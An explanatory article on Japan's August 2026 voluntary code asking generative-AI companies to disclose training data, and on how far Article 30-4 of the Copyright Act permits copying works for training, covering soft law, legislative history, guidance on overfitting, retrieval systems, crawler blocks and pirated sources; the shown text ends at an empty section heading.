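# Japan's 2026 disclosure code for AI training data and the machine-learning exception in Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act

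## What is the code, and which copyright ideas are needed to understand it?

The Principles Code on intellectual property protection and transparency for generative AI is a voluntary code that Japan's government adopted on 25 August 2026. It applies to companies that offer the public generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, software or other content. The code asks these companies to publish an outline of the data used to train their systems, and to answer certain questions about that data from rights holders (owners of copyright or a related right) and users. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* that the code covers both domestic operators and overseas operators serving Japan. The code followed growing concern that developers might be training models on texts and images without consent, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI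 Firms to Disclose Training Data*.

Japanese law does not generally require developers to get consent before copying works to train AI. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets a developer copy protected works for purposes such as data analysis, provided that the aim is not to enjoy what the works express and that the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. If a developer may copy most works without asking, it is not obvious what anyone gains from a code that discloses which ones it copied. Where the exception does not apply, a creator might want that information to bring a claim, so it matters whether the government intended disclosure to help with such claims.

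### Copying in training and copying in outputs

Copyright gives the owner of a work control over particular acts, and the act that matters most for training is copying. The reproduction right is the exclusive right to copy a work in some fixed form. Saving a manga page from a website to a hard disk is a reproduction, and so is photocopying the printed page. A copyright exception lets people do such an act without the owner's permission. For example, one of Japan's exceptions allows a viewer to record a television programme at home to watch later.

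Training a model involves a good deal of reproduction. A developer first gathers material, often with a crawler (a program that visits web pages and saves what it finds) or by acquiring datasets compiled by others. The developer then removes duplicates and junk and converts the text or pictures into numbers. During training itself, the model takes in these numbers in batches and makes predictions, such as which fragment of a word comes next. A procedure compares each prediction with the real data and adjusts the model's internal values, called weights, to reduce the error. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times.

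Collecting and cleaning training data normally puts complete copies of works on the developer's machines. That is enough to engage the reproduction right, even if nobody looks at the copies and the finished model never displays them. Without an exception, the developer would need permission from the copyright owner of every protected work in the dataset. The finished model is a large set of weights rather than a collection of the original files, although models can memorise some passages or images and reproduce them almost intact.

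Whether an output infringes copyright is a separate legal question from whether the training was lawful. If a user's prompt produces a picture that closely resembles someone's illustration, making or posting that picture may infringe copyright even if the training was lawful. Conversely, a developer may copy works unlawfully to train a model whose outputs resemble none of them.

Under Japanese law, an output infringes copyright only if it is both similar to an earlier work and dependent on it. Similarity means that a person can recognise the earlier work's creative expression in the later one; sharing an idea or a general style is not enough. A new cat in a familiar watercolour style would not normally count as similar, but one with the same face, markings and pose as a known cartoon cat probably would. Dependence (*ikyo* or *ikyo-sei*) means that the later work's maker drew on the earlier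 work rather than creating the same thing independently. In 1978 Japan's Supreme Court rejected a claim over the song "One Rainy Night in Tokyo" because its composer had not known the older tune.

Dependence is harder to establish with generative AI, because the user who typed the prompt may never have seen the illustration, while the model may have trained on it. It then matters whether the work was in the training data, and usually only the developer can know. This is the situation behind the typical request in the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* (the government's provisional English translation). A creator finds AI-generated content that resembles work on her website and asks whether the developer's crawler covered the site's domain.

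Some people who discussed the code wanted the law to treat the two stages very differently. The study group, the government's expert panel on intellectual property rights in the AI era, debated a draft on 12 December 2025. In the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第10回）* (2025), a member named Takenaka favours relatively loose rules "upstream", where companies develop models, and strict punishment "downstream", where outputs infringe. She worried that heavy rules on development would drive away foreign companies, especially American ones, that might otherwise choose Japanese partners for work on robots and other machinery. Her approach makes sense if the harm to creators comes from outputs that compete with or copy their work. It would help an illustrator who objects to the training itself much less, since she may never find an infringing output.

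### Soft law and the investors' code

The code is soft law, a set of norms that a public body publishes and hopes people will follow but that courts would not enforce. According to the Cabinet Office text, the code is not legally binding, and it does not compel companies to reveal trade secrets or information about safety and security. Each company decides whether to accept it. A company that does follows a "comply or explain" approach, either carrying out each principle or publishing its reasons for not doing so.

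A company can accept the code, decline to answer individual questions about its training data, and still follow the code as its drafters intended, as long as it publishes a reasoned explanation. There are some limits on what counts as a reason. For instance, a company that has not set up a process for answering questions should also state when it expects to have one.

Japan had used the same method in corporate governance for more than a decade, through its Stewardship Code. The code sets out how institutional investors, such as asset managers and pension funds, should behave towards the companies whose shares they hold. The Financial Services Agency (2017) says it set up a council of experts in August 2013 to draft the principles, and Japan for Sustainability notes that they followed a British code of 2010. The Japanese code appeared on 26 February 2014. In the 2025 revision, the Financial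 Services Agency (2025) still calls it "not a law or a legally binding regulation", and an investor who finds a principle unsuitable may explain why instead of following it.

The AI code also borrows the Stewardship Code's system of public listing. The Financial Services Agency publishes a list of investors that have accepted the Stewardship Code, as a notice reposted in Mondo Visione's *Japan Financial Services Agency* (2026) shows. The Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Office, which drafted the AI code and serves as its secretariat, keeps a similar list with links to each company's published statement. Companies should normally review their statements every year. The secretariat does not check the statements or answer outsiders' questions about them.

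Somebody else therefore has to judge the explanations, and here the analogy with investors seems weaker. An asset manager explains itself to clients, who can take their money elsewhere if the explanation is poor. A manga artist whose pages turned up in a training set is usually not the AI company's customer and has no business to withdraw. Under the code, the market is still expected to reward good practice, and this could plausibly happen in at least one way. A comment in the Cabinet Office's *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026), a summary of responses to the draft, expressed the hope that businesses would consult the disclosures when choosing an AI supplier. A corporate buyer worried about infringing outputs has a reason to read the disclosures and some bargaining power.

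Fukui, another member of the study group, was sceptical in December. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he considered the arrangement voluntary at two levels, since companies could ignore the code altogether, or accept it and explain why they weren't following much of it. He argued that people generally follow codes because of some legal risk or incentive. He expected Japanese companies to behave conscientiously but feared that the large foreign platforms would only appear to comply, putting domestic firms at a disadvantage.

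Okada Jun, a lawyer on the panel, thought the code would be useful even if some companies disregarded it, because a public record of who complies, who explains and who ignores it could serve as evidence if the government later considers binding rules. In the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026), the minutes of the meeting at which the panel approved the text, secretariat officials call the code a starting point and accept that legislation might have to follow if experience shows a need for it. Takenaka had opposed such a progression in December because she did not think the failure of the voluntary approach would by itself justify legal regulation.

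### The AI Promotion Act

The code's opening sentence draws on the "spirit" of Act No. 53 of 2025, usually called the AI Promotion Act. This is mainly a law to encourage the development and use of AI. It sets out basic principles, requires the government to adopt a national AI plan, and creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet, headed by the Prime Minister. One Asia Lawyers, in *日本の AI 法制* (2026), count 28 articles and no penalties, and consider only Article 7 to be addressed in substance to companies. The Act took full effect on 1 September 2025 and does not amend the Copyright Act.

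"Spirit" is a vague basis, and businesses noticed. The Japan Association of New Economy, in *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に対する提出意見案* (2026), asked the government to specify which article the code rested on. The adopted text still cites none. Four provisions in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) are candidates:

- Article 3(4) comes closest in subject. It lists copyright infringement among the harms that improper development or use of AI could facilitate, and calls for transparency in those processes, along with other necessary measures.
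- Article 7 says that businesses developing, providing or using AI must cooperate with measures that the national government takes under the Act.
- Article 13 tells the government to establish guidelines, and take other necessary measures, to ensure that people develop and use AI appropriately.
- Article 16 has the government analyse cases in which AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and give guidance and advice on the basis of what it learns.

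In the December minutes, study group member Okumura connected the code to Articles 3(4) and 7. He explained that Article 3(4) states the aim and that under Article 7 businesses should act accordingly, but that both are too abstract for a company to know what to do. The code supplies examples, within a statute that deliberately contains no sanctions. His account is reasonable, but it does not turn the code into an obligation, because a general duty to cooperate, with no penalty attached, can hardly make an expressly non-binding document binding.

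The government had already used Article 13, which looks like the more natural basis for a set of guidelines, for a different document. That was a general guideline on the appropriate use of AI, which the AI Strategic Headquarters finalised on 19 December 2025, a week before the draft code went out for comment. The phrase "other necessary measures" is broad enough to cover the code as well, so the Act supports the code's general aim and probably provides sufficient authority for a voluntary text. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, a Kyodo report, called the draft "based on" the AI law, which is fair only in this loose sense. Fukui thought the Act was the wrong place for anything stronger, and that minimum legal duties on transparency, or on respecting a website's machine-readable instructions to crawlers, belonged in copyright law.

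### From the study group to the first filings

The code took almost three years to emerge, though most of the drafting happened in the last of them. The main dates, several of them from Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | The study group meets for the first time; it holds seven meetings by 22 April 2024 and publishes an interim report |
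| 24 October 2025 | The study group resumes its meetings |
| 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 | The secretariat invites public comment on a draft |
| 18 August 2026 | The study group approves a revised draft, leaving final changes of wording to its chair |
| 25 August 2026 | The government adopts the code |
| 26 October 2026 | The secretariat begins to accept companies' filings |

The Cabinet Office counted 2,161 comments in the consultation, including repeat submissions from the same people. The respondents included 99 companies and other organisations.

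Onoda, the minister responsible for intellectual property strategy, announced the adoption at a press conference on 25 August. Akinai quotes Onoda as saying that the aim is an environment in which the public can use generative AI safely and with confidence, so that wider use in turn drives development. "I hope to see that kind of virtuous circle take shape," Onoda said, in translation. The circle, as quoted, does not include creators, but the code's stated purpose is to provide a safe environment for rights holders as well as users, and to balance progress in generative AI with the protection of intellectual property.

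## What does Article 30-4 allow?

Article 30-4 consists of a general permission, three examples and a closing proviso. Anyone may exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" as long as their aim is neither to enjoy the ideas or feelings it expresses nor to have someone else enjoy them (*Copyright Act*, the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation). Under the proviso, the permission does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the work's type and purpose and how the person uses it.

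### The elements

The scope of Article 30-4 depends largely on the meaning of "enjoy" (*kyōju*). The most detailed official account is *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方* (2019), guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government department responsible for copyright. It does not bind courts. Under the guidance, an act has an enjoyment purpose if it aims to satisfy someone's intellectual or emotional wants through reading, watching or hearing the work. Showing a film to an audience has this purpose, but repeatedly printing a painting to check a new printer's colours does not.

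The Agency judges a use's purpose by the circumstances as well as by what the user says. If a company showed a film to a large audience and called the event a test of technology for moving people's emotions, the Agency would still treat it as an ordinary screening. A use also loses the exception if any of its purposes is enjoyment, even if that is not the main one. For example, an electronics shop that plays a commercial Blu-ray so that customers can compare televisions would not qualify, because it knows that some of them will simply watch the film.

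The Agency takes "enjoy" to refer to people, so a machine that processes a novel during training does not enjoy it, even if the process closely resembles reading.

The article lists three typical uses without enjoyment:

- **Technical testing.** A person may use works in tests to develop technology for recording them or otherwise exploiting them, as in the printer example.
- **Data analysis.** This means extracting elements such as language, sounds or images from a large number of works or other large body of information, then comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing them. AI training normally belongs here.
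- **Processing without human perception.** A computer may use a work in the course of processing data if nobody perceives the expression. For computer programs, this does not extend to running them.

The English translation still defines data analysis as "statistical analysis", but lawmakers removed the word "statistical" from the Japanese text in 2018, and it does not appear in the version in force on 21 May 2026, reproduced in CRIC's *Copyright Act* (2026). The Agency explains that other kinds of analysis had become possible, and that the change extends the exception to data collection for deep learning, the method behind today's generative models. Someone relying on the English alone could argue needlessly about whether training a neural network counts as statistical analysis.

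Uses outside the list can still qualify. The Agency gives the example of a language researcher who copies texts to trace how the spelling of a word changed over time. A person reads these copies, but only to study the spelling.

"In any way" means the permission covers more than copying. In the Agency's view, a company that has collected training data may also supply it to another developer, as long as the data is used only for AI development.

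"To the extent considered necessary" is harder to interpret, because the article sets no limit on the number of works or how long they can be stored. The phrase can hardly rule out copying on a huge scale, since data analysis by definition involves a large amount of material. It probably matters more for what a developer does beyond the analysis. For example, the Agency warns testers of cameras and printers that using works more than a test reasonably requires may itself suggest an enjoyment purpose.

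Finally, the proviso protects the owner's market. The Agency asks whether the use would conflict with the market for the work or obstruct a potential one, as when a developer copies a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The older, narrower exceptions had no such condition because lawmakers did not expect the uses covered to cause unreasonable harm. The Agency says the new article needed one because it would also cover uses nobody could yet foresee, and treaties require Japan to protect authors' legitimate interests.

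### How the article came about

Japan introduced an exception for data analysis in 2009, in what was then Article 47-7. It was one of several new exceptions for computer processing, including one for search engines. The Agency says they were introduced because copyright formally covered many of the copies that computers make during processing, even though these copies did not unreasonably harm copyright owners.

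The first Article 30-4 followed in 2012 and dealt only with technical testing. A side-by-side comparison from SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center, shows that it also covered only works already made public. The present article has no such limit. Maeda's lecture slides, *柔軟な権利制限規定について* (2019), trace the present article to both this testing exception and the earlier data-analysis exception.

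Meanwhile, businesses wanted something more flexible. Some favoured an equivalent of American fair use, a general defence that lets courts decide case by case whether a use is fair. According to Maeda, a request for examples of uses that needed easier access to works brought in 112 in July 2015. But in April 2017 the copyright subdivision of the Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises the government, opposed general fair use. According to the Agency, most Japanese companies preferred clear rules and disliked going to court, and lawsuits often cost copyright owners more than they recovered. An open-ended clause might therefore help unfair uses more than fair ones.

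The subdivision recommended several exceptions, with more flexible wording where the risk to copyright owners was lower. Article 30-4 covers uses that normally do owners no harm, so its wording is very flexible. The Diet, Japan's parliament, enacted it on 18 May 2018, according to *著作権法の一部を改正する法律（平成30年改正）の概要* (2018), and it took effect on 1 January 2019.

The official justification starts from the idea that people pay for a work because they want to read, watch or hear it. Copying and distribution come before that enjoyment, so the law gives authors control over them to give authors a chance to charge. A use that involves no enjoyment doesn't take away that chance, so the law can normally permit it without hurting the owner.

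Lawmakers did have AI in mind, since the Agency names deep learning among the activities that the reform should help, including analysing software for security flaws and searching for information. The services it describes, such as plagiarism detection, mostly help people find or assess works. The vote came more than four years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the question of what happens when a model trained on illustrations produces illustrations for sale was not yet pressing.

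### An ordinary case

Suppose a company in Osaka is building a language model to draft replies to customers. Its crawler visits a public blog where a cook writes essays about regional noodles.

1. The crawler saves an essay in full. This is a reproduction, but the company wants to extract patterns from a large body of text and has no interest in anyone savouring the essay.
2. Software cleans the text and converts it into numbers. The company still needs the exception here, because preprocessing can involve reproduction too, as WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* points out.
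3. An engineer opens a few pages to check that the cleaning worked. The example about processing without human perception no longer fits this step, but the engineer is checking quality, much like the person examining the printer's colours.
4. The company sends the dataset to a contractor, which trains the model. The exception covers this too if the contractor uses the data only for AI development.
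5. The company considers the proviso. The cook does not sell her essays as a dataset for analysis, so the copying displaces no such sale, and the proviso probably does not apply.

The company can then charge for the model. It owes the cook nothing and does not have to tell her that it copied her essay. Article 30-4 might not have allowed the copying if the company had set out to make the model reproduce her prose.

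### What the article does not require

Four conditions that one might expect in such an exception are missing from Article 30-4. The Copyright Act uses each of them elsewhere, as CRIC's text shows:

| Condition | In Article 30-4 | Where the Act does impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial use only | No | Article 38(1) allows free public performances only if they are non-profit |
| Payment to the owner | No | Articles 33(2), 35(2) and 36(2) require it for textbooks, schools' online transmission and commercial exams |
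| A right to opt out by notice | No | Articles 32(2) and 39(1) let a notice forbid the reprinting of government publicity material and newspaper editorials |
| A duty to inform the author | No | Articles 33(2) and 34(2) require it for textbooks and educational broadcasts |

The comparison makes it hard to treat the gaps as oversights. A court could hardly read a non-profit condition into Article 30-4 when the same Act states one for a school concert. *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes*, an English-language article about the reform, concludes that Article 30-4 widely permits text and data mining, including for commercial purposes.

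The lack of an opt-out is probably the most important omission for creators. A newspaper can stop other papers from reprinting an editorial by printing a notice beside it, but that notice does not by itself stop a developer from training on the editorial. EU law, by contrast, lets owners reserve their works from commercial data mining. In Japan, a notice might still bear on the proviso if it is part of a wider effort to sell the material for analysis.

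Article 30-4 does not require a developer that relies on it to keep a list of the works it copied, let alone publish one. The code addresses this gap, though only by request.

### Can terms of use exclude it?

Many websites forbid scraping or AI training in their terms of use. Article 30-4 does not specify whether such terms override the exception. The Agency's guidance addresses this only for reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works). The Agency considers that reverse engineering is not copyright infringement even if the program's terms prohibit it, but warns people to be careful about the terms. The same reasoning should apply to training, so a developer that ignores a website's terms does not infringe copyright for that reason, but may be in breach of contract.

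Copyright binds everyone, while a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. A company that subscribes to a news archive and accepts its terms has presumably made a contract. But if a crawler collects an open web page whose terms are behind a link at the bottom, its operator may not be bound by them. If the subscriber passes its copies to another developer, the archive may have a contractual claim against the subscriber but not against the developer.

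There is also disagreement about whether a term that bans training is valid. The argument for validity is that Article 30-4 limits copyright but doesn't give developers a right of access, so companies can still agree to stricter conditions. The argument against is that if every website could ban training in its standard terms, copyright owners would regain much of the control that the Diet removed in 2018. A developer could argue that such a ban is void under Article 90 of the Civil Code, which invalidates agreements contrary to public policy. That argument seems weaker against a restriction that two companies negotiated in a paid data licence than against unread standard terms.

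### The case for and against the article

Matsushita (2025), a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, defends broad permission in detail in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について*. He argues that machine learning involves no human perception and so has no enjoyment purpose, even if the developer wants the model to produce expressive works. This goes further than the Agency, which considers all the circumstances of a use. Matsushita would also limit the proviso to harm in markets for uses without enjoyment, such as the sale of datasets. In his view, an illustrator's loss of commissions to a model would not count directly.

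Matsushita adds that training becomes a problem only when a model's output resembles an existing work. The owner can then sue over the output, so a broad exception for training does not harm her. This is close to Takenaka's position in the study group. The argument works only if the owner can prove dependence, and suing over outputs does not protect her from cheap new pictures that compete with her work without copying it.

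Creators' organisations have objected to the exception. In July 2023 JASRAC, the main society that collects royalties for Japanese songwriters, complained that the article allowed commercial developers to take a free ride on creators' work. In August four press and publishing bodies, including the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association, warned in a joint statement that developers could generate content in bulk without returning any value to the owners of the works used for training.

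The dispute is partly about which harms copyright should prevent. If copyright should only secure payment from people who enjoy a work, the 2018 reasoning still holds, because nobody enjoys the training copy. But if it should also help creators make a living, a use without enjoyment can do serious damage, because the resulting model can draw customers away from the people whose works trained it. Shimanami, a Kobe University law professor who takes part in the Agency's discussions on AI and copyright, was interviewed for KTV's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI* (2026). He said that something must be wrong with a legal system that leaves people in the creative industries unable to support themselves, but warned that excessively strong rights could kill off a useful technology.

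### Proposals to change it

As of December 2026, the Diet had not amended Article 30-4 since 2018, and the government had not proposed to do so. On 17 June 2026, the Diet amended other parts of the Copyright Act to give performers and record producers a right to fees for background music in shops and similar places, as Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported in *小規模事業者に配慮を* (2026).

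The government has preferred to explain the existing law. Its main documents are the General Understanding, which a subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs completed in March 2024, and a checklist based on it, which the Agency produced that July. In April 2026, the secretariat's progress report, *「知的財産推進計画2025」の進捗状況* (2026), listed these documents and related publicity as the Agency's work on AI and copyright.

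The next annual strategy, the government's *Intellectual Property Promotion Plan 2026*, acknowledges that creators and rights holders are worried about infringement. In response, it calls for adopting the code, promoting payment to creators, and studying how AI summary services should treat robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. The Agency is also running a multi-year project to test ways of selling works as data. The plan also prepares for stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights, according to *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026). It leaves open the possibility of new legislation on imitations of actors' voices, but makes no similar suggestion for Article 30-4.

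Some opposition parties have been more willing to change the law. Ronten Map's *生成AIによる著作物の無断学習を法律で規制すべきか* (2026), an AI-generated guide to public debates, reports that the Communist Party called for an amendment in its October 2024 platform and that the Democratic Party for the People wanted one considered.

On 2 November 2026, the Agency opened a consultation on changes to the cabinet order and ministerial rules under the Copyright Act. Its notice does not describe the changes. They cannot alter Article 30-4, because only the Diet can amend an Act and the article leaves no details for a cabinet order to fill in.

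## When does training fall outside the exception?

The Diet has not amended Article 30-4, so its limits depend on interpretation. The most detailed interpretation, the General Understanding, covers models built to reproduce their training material, AI systems that look up documents, and the copying of data sold for analysis. Whether a case falls outside the exception often depends on facts about the developer that outsiders can't see.

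### What authority does the guidance have?

The subcommittee that wrote the General Understanding had thirteen members. Most were law professors or practising lawyers, and one was a judge in the Tokyo District Court's intellectual property division. Ueno (2024) reports in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* that the draft drew 24,938 public comments. Ueno, one of the professors on the subcommittee, argued for keeping the proviso narrow.

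The document does not bind courts. In the subcommittee's view, copyright governs relations between private parties, so judges must interpret it case by case. The members offered their view because there was hardly any case law on generative AI in March 2024, and they declined to judge any existing system. A court might still find the document persuasive where the members agreed. The main text normally gives the prevailing view, and footnotes record individual members' objections.

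The Agency's checklist has no greater authority, so whether a developer follows every item does not automatically determine liability.

The Agency also explains there that in a lawsuit, the party relying on an exception generally has to show that it meets the conditions. It therefore advises developers to record which datasets they used, how their crawlers collected material, and why they trained a model as they did. But the copyright owner would probably have to prove the harm to her market under the proviso, because Japanese courts usually expect the party who benefits from a proviso to prove the facts behind it.

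The subcommittee expected to revisit the General Understanding as cases accumulated and technology changed. Slides from a 2025 event at WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, still presented it as Japan's general account of AI and copyright. The Agency's notice *第26期 文化審議会 著作権分科会 政策小委員会（第2回）を開催します*, for a meeting of the Council's copyright policy subcommittee on 9 November 2026, listed hearings on piracy but no revision of the General Understanding. An Osaka lawsuit that KTV called unprecedented in September 2026 is unlikely to test Article 30-4. In it, a company that sells AI-generated pictures of hair models accuses a salon of reworking them with AI.

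Article 30-4 matters only where Japanese law applies. The subcommittee considered Japanese law more likely to apply if the program that collects the training data runs on a server in Japan. A creator might therefore need to know where a foreign company copied their work.

### Training a model to reproduce particular works

Suppose a games studio wants artwork like one illustrator's. It trains an existing image model further on sixty of her drawings, perhaps using LoRA, a method that can strongly change a model's output with a small dataset. If the studio wants the model to output the creative expression in those drawings, even in part, the subcommittee considers that an enjoyment purpose alongside the analytical one. The exception would therefore not apply, and the studio would need the illustrator's permission.

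The subcommittee's clearest example of training outside the exception is deliberate overfitting. A model overfits when it learns its training examples too closely and reproduces them instead of learning general patterns. Developers normally try to avoid overfitting, but one who wants near-copies might cause it on purpose.

An overview from the Cabinet Office (内閣府) gives a similar example, in which a studio extracts information from landscape photographs to make a 3D video. If the studio wants viewers to recognise the essential expressive features of the originals, it is also using the photographs for enjoyment, and Article 30-4 does not cover the extraction.

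Imitating a style is different, because copyright does not protect a style that is only an idea. The studio could train its model to apply the illustrator's pale washes and thin outlines to new subjects. But if the same fox, with the same face and torn scarf, appears in most of the sixty drawings, they share creative expression as well as a style, and training a model to produce that fox would fall outside the exception. Teaching material from AXIES, an association of Japanese universities, draws on the Agency's August 2024 explanation and makes the same distinction. It excludes from the exception training on a creator's works "for generating the creative expressions of that creator".

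The subcommittee did not try to draw a general line between style and expression. It also did not decide whether the exception applies when a developer uses a small dataset and knows that the works in it will strongly influence the output, but does not specifically intend to reproduce them. That depends on whether a court would conclude, from all the facts, that the developer aimed to produce output in which people could directly perceive the works' expression.

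Developers will rarely admit to such an aim. The exception depends on their purpose when they copied the works, so a lookalike that appears months later is weak evidence by itself. The subcommittee would give more weight to lookalikes that appear remarkably often, unless users caused them by asking for the works. It added the word "remarkably" after Ueno objected that, under the December 2023 draft, businesses might feel they had to prevent even frequent lookalikes to keep the exception. According to the Agency's checklist, measures to prevent lookalikes also help a developer show that it had no enjoyment purpose.

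The illustrator normally couldn't see the training set or the engineers' instructions, but she could test the model with neutral prompts and count how often her fox appears. If the training set consisted almost entirely of her drawings, that would probably make an enjoyment purpose easier to infer, though it would not prove one.

Some lawyers reject this limit altogether. According to Ueno, the legal scholar Yasuyuki Echi and Makiko Takabe, a former chief judge of the Intellectual Property High Court, think that data analysis always qualifies because Article 30-4 lists it by name. Their reading would protect even deliberate overfitting during training, so the illustrator would have to rely on the proviso or sue over the output.

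Most academics and practitioners share the Agency's view of mixed purposes, according to *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection*, an article from AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property specialists. Ueno finds that view understandable because Article 47-5 separately permits minor outputs from computerised analysis and the copying needed to prepare for them. This argument seems good, because lawmakers would hardly have needed to permit the preparatory copying separately if Article 30-4 already covered all copying for analysis, whatever the intended output.

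If the studio's copying is unlawful, the illustrator can ask a court to stop it. She may also be able to have her drawings removed from a dataset that the studio is likely to use again. She can get damages only if the studio acted intentionally or negligently. In the subcommittee's view, courts would not usually order a developer to destroy the trained model, because most models are not copies of their training data. They might do so if a model, such as one that was deliberately overfitted, is very likely to generate works similar to those it was trained on, since the original works' expression could then remain in the model.

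### Systems that look up documents

A company can also supply works to a model that never trained on them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system looks up documents when a user asks a question and uses them in its answer. The company first copies the documents into a database and often converts them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that help software find passages close in meaning to the question.

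Suppose a company copies essays from walking blogs into a database for a travel assistant. Article 30-4 can cover the copying if the database is meant to provide routes, distances and bus times in new wording, because copyright does not protect those facts. The subcommittee considers that the article does not apply if the company intends the assistant to repeat the writers' descriptions, even in part.

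The service may still be lawful under Article 47-5, which allows minor uses of works already available to the public. The article covers services that search for information, or analyse data by computer, and provide the results. The use must be incidental to providing those results, so the article does not cover a service whose main purpose is to supply the works' expression. There is no fixed word limit, and whether a use is minor depends on factors such as the proportion of the work used, the amount, and how precisely the service displays it.

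Ueno gives two examples from before the debate about RAG. A plagiarism checker may show the passages that match a submitted article. A service that recommends medical treatment may show parts of the case reports behind its recommendation.

The travel assistant could probably suggest a route and add a quoted sentence about a damaged bridge. It could not rely on Article 47-5 to reproduce a writer's account of the whole walk, because that would take too much of the essay and might well be the main thing the user wanted. The article also poorly suits image generators. When a new picture contains expression from an old one, that expression is part of the result, and in the subcommittee's view the use is no longer incidental.

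In *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026), the minutes of a study group hearing on 23 April, the Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association says that many users are satisfied with an AI answer and never visit the source, which threatens stations that depend on advertising. On the subcommittee's interpretation, Article 30-4 does not stop a company from building a service that only reports the time and place of a fire, even if a station loses visitors as a result. The station has a better case if the company wants the answers to include wording from the station's reporters. Japanese newspapers are already suing Perplexity, an AI search company that looks up sources to answer questions.

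### Data for sale and blocked websites

The proviso's standard example, which nobody disputes, is copying a database sold for data analysis. The subcommittee extended this example to websites. Suppose a newspaper lets people read its articles free online but charges AI developers for an API, through which software can request the archive in a form suitable for analysis. If a developer crawls the free pages instead of paying, the copying may fall under the proviso even though the developer never used the API, because the collected articles may amount to a copy of the database. Copying part of the database can be enough if that part contains some of the database's creative expression.

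Ueno considers this much narrower than it looks. In his view, the newspaper would have to clear several hurdles:

- The database must itself be a copyright work, with creativity in how its maker selected or arranged the information.
- Its maker must have organised it for easy use in analysis. An ordinary article archive does not qualify merely because the newspaper licenses it for that purpose.
- The developer's collection must be similar to the database in its creative selection. For a news archive, this could involve the choice of which events to cover.

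Even then, the developer would infringe only the copyright in the database. A freelance journalist whose essay is in the archive would have no claim over the essay on this basis. Ueno criticises the Agency's checklist for suggesting that authors can legally prevent unauthorised training by arranging for a collection that includes their works to be sold as training data. His criticism seems right, because the subcommittee expressly limited its conclusion to the database.

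Technical blocks matter mainly as evidence of a market for the works as data. The subcommittee did not think an owner's objection could trigger the proviso by itself, since exceptions exist to permit uses without the owner's consent. If an illustrator uses robots.txt to disallow AI crawlers but has no plans to sell her pictures as data, a developer that ignores the file probably stays within Article 30-4.

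The result may be different for a publisher that blocks crawlers and has previously licensed its archive for analysis. A court could infer from this that the publisher plans to sell a database containing the blocked pages. A developer that gets round the block and collects many of the pages may then damage the future market for that database, and so lose the exception in relation to it. Blocking several of the main AI crawlers can support the inference, even if the publisher does not block them all, while leaving a site open tends to suggest that no such database is on sale. The subcommittee cited *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* as publishers that block AI crawlers and license their articles for analysis.

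Some members objected to this reasoning, and one footnote records the opinion that getting round a block does not necessarily damage the future market, and that the proviso should not apply even if it does. A comment on Meiji University's website criticised the draft for going too far into hypothetical cases like this one before any real dispute had arisen. The criticism has some force because a court would have to infer a planned sale from a block and past dealings, then assess the damage to a database that might not exist yet.

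The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE, 2024) praised the draft and wrote that many AI developers already respect robots.txt. Under the checklist, all developers should now respect technical blocks, although the subcommittee thought ignoring them might be unlawful only in a narrower situation.

### Pirated copies

In December 2023, the Agency's list of issues for the subcommittee included whether the proviso covers training on pirated copies. The final text contains no general rule that it does.

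The subcommittee noted that often only the copyright owner can tell whether an online copy is unlawful. Infringing copies range from whole manga on pirate sites to social media posts that don't meet the conditions for quotation. A developer that picks up some of these in a broad crawl therefore does not seem to lose the protection of Article 30-4 for that reason alone. Ueno points out that the exception does not require lawful access or a lawful source. Article 47-5 is stricter, since it expressly excludes anyone who makes a minor use of a work while knowing that its publication infringed copyright.

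The subcommittee says developers should strictly refrain from crawling a site they know hosts pirated copies, such as one with thousands of pirated manga. However, the consequence it describes concerns the model's later outputs. A developer that knowingly used a pirate site is more likely to be responsible if the model produces infringing material. A footnote records a stronger opinion, that the proviso itself is more likely to apply if the developer knew or should have known that the copies were pirated.

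Normally the user who generates an infringing picture is responsible for it. But Japanese courts sometimes treat a business as the infringer even when a customer gave the instruction. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court held that a company running a remote television recording service could count as the one making the copies.

For generative AI, the subcommittee would consider how often the model produces infringing material, and whether the developer knew this was likely but did nothing to prevent it. A developer with effective filters is less likely to be held responsible, even when a user deliberately asks for a copy. Knowingly collecting data from a pirate site counts against the developer. The risk of being held responsible is especially high if the developer uses a few pirated works for additional training, foresees infringing outputs, and fails to take steps that could have prevented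 them.

Evidence that a developer used a pirate site would therefore be most useful to a manga artist who has found an infringing output. If she objects only to the training, an argument based on that evidence would be much less certain.

The commercial broadcasters told the study group that, even on the Agency's own view, developers need to exclude illegally uploaded programmes from training. The subcommittee urged developers to avoid known pirate sites, but it did not conclude that every use of an illegally uploaded programme for training is unlawful.

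### How narrow are the limits?

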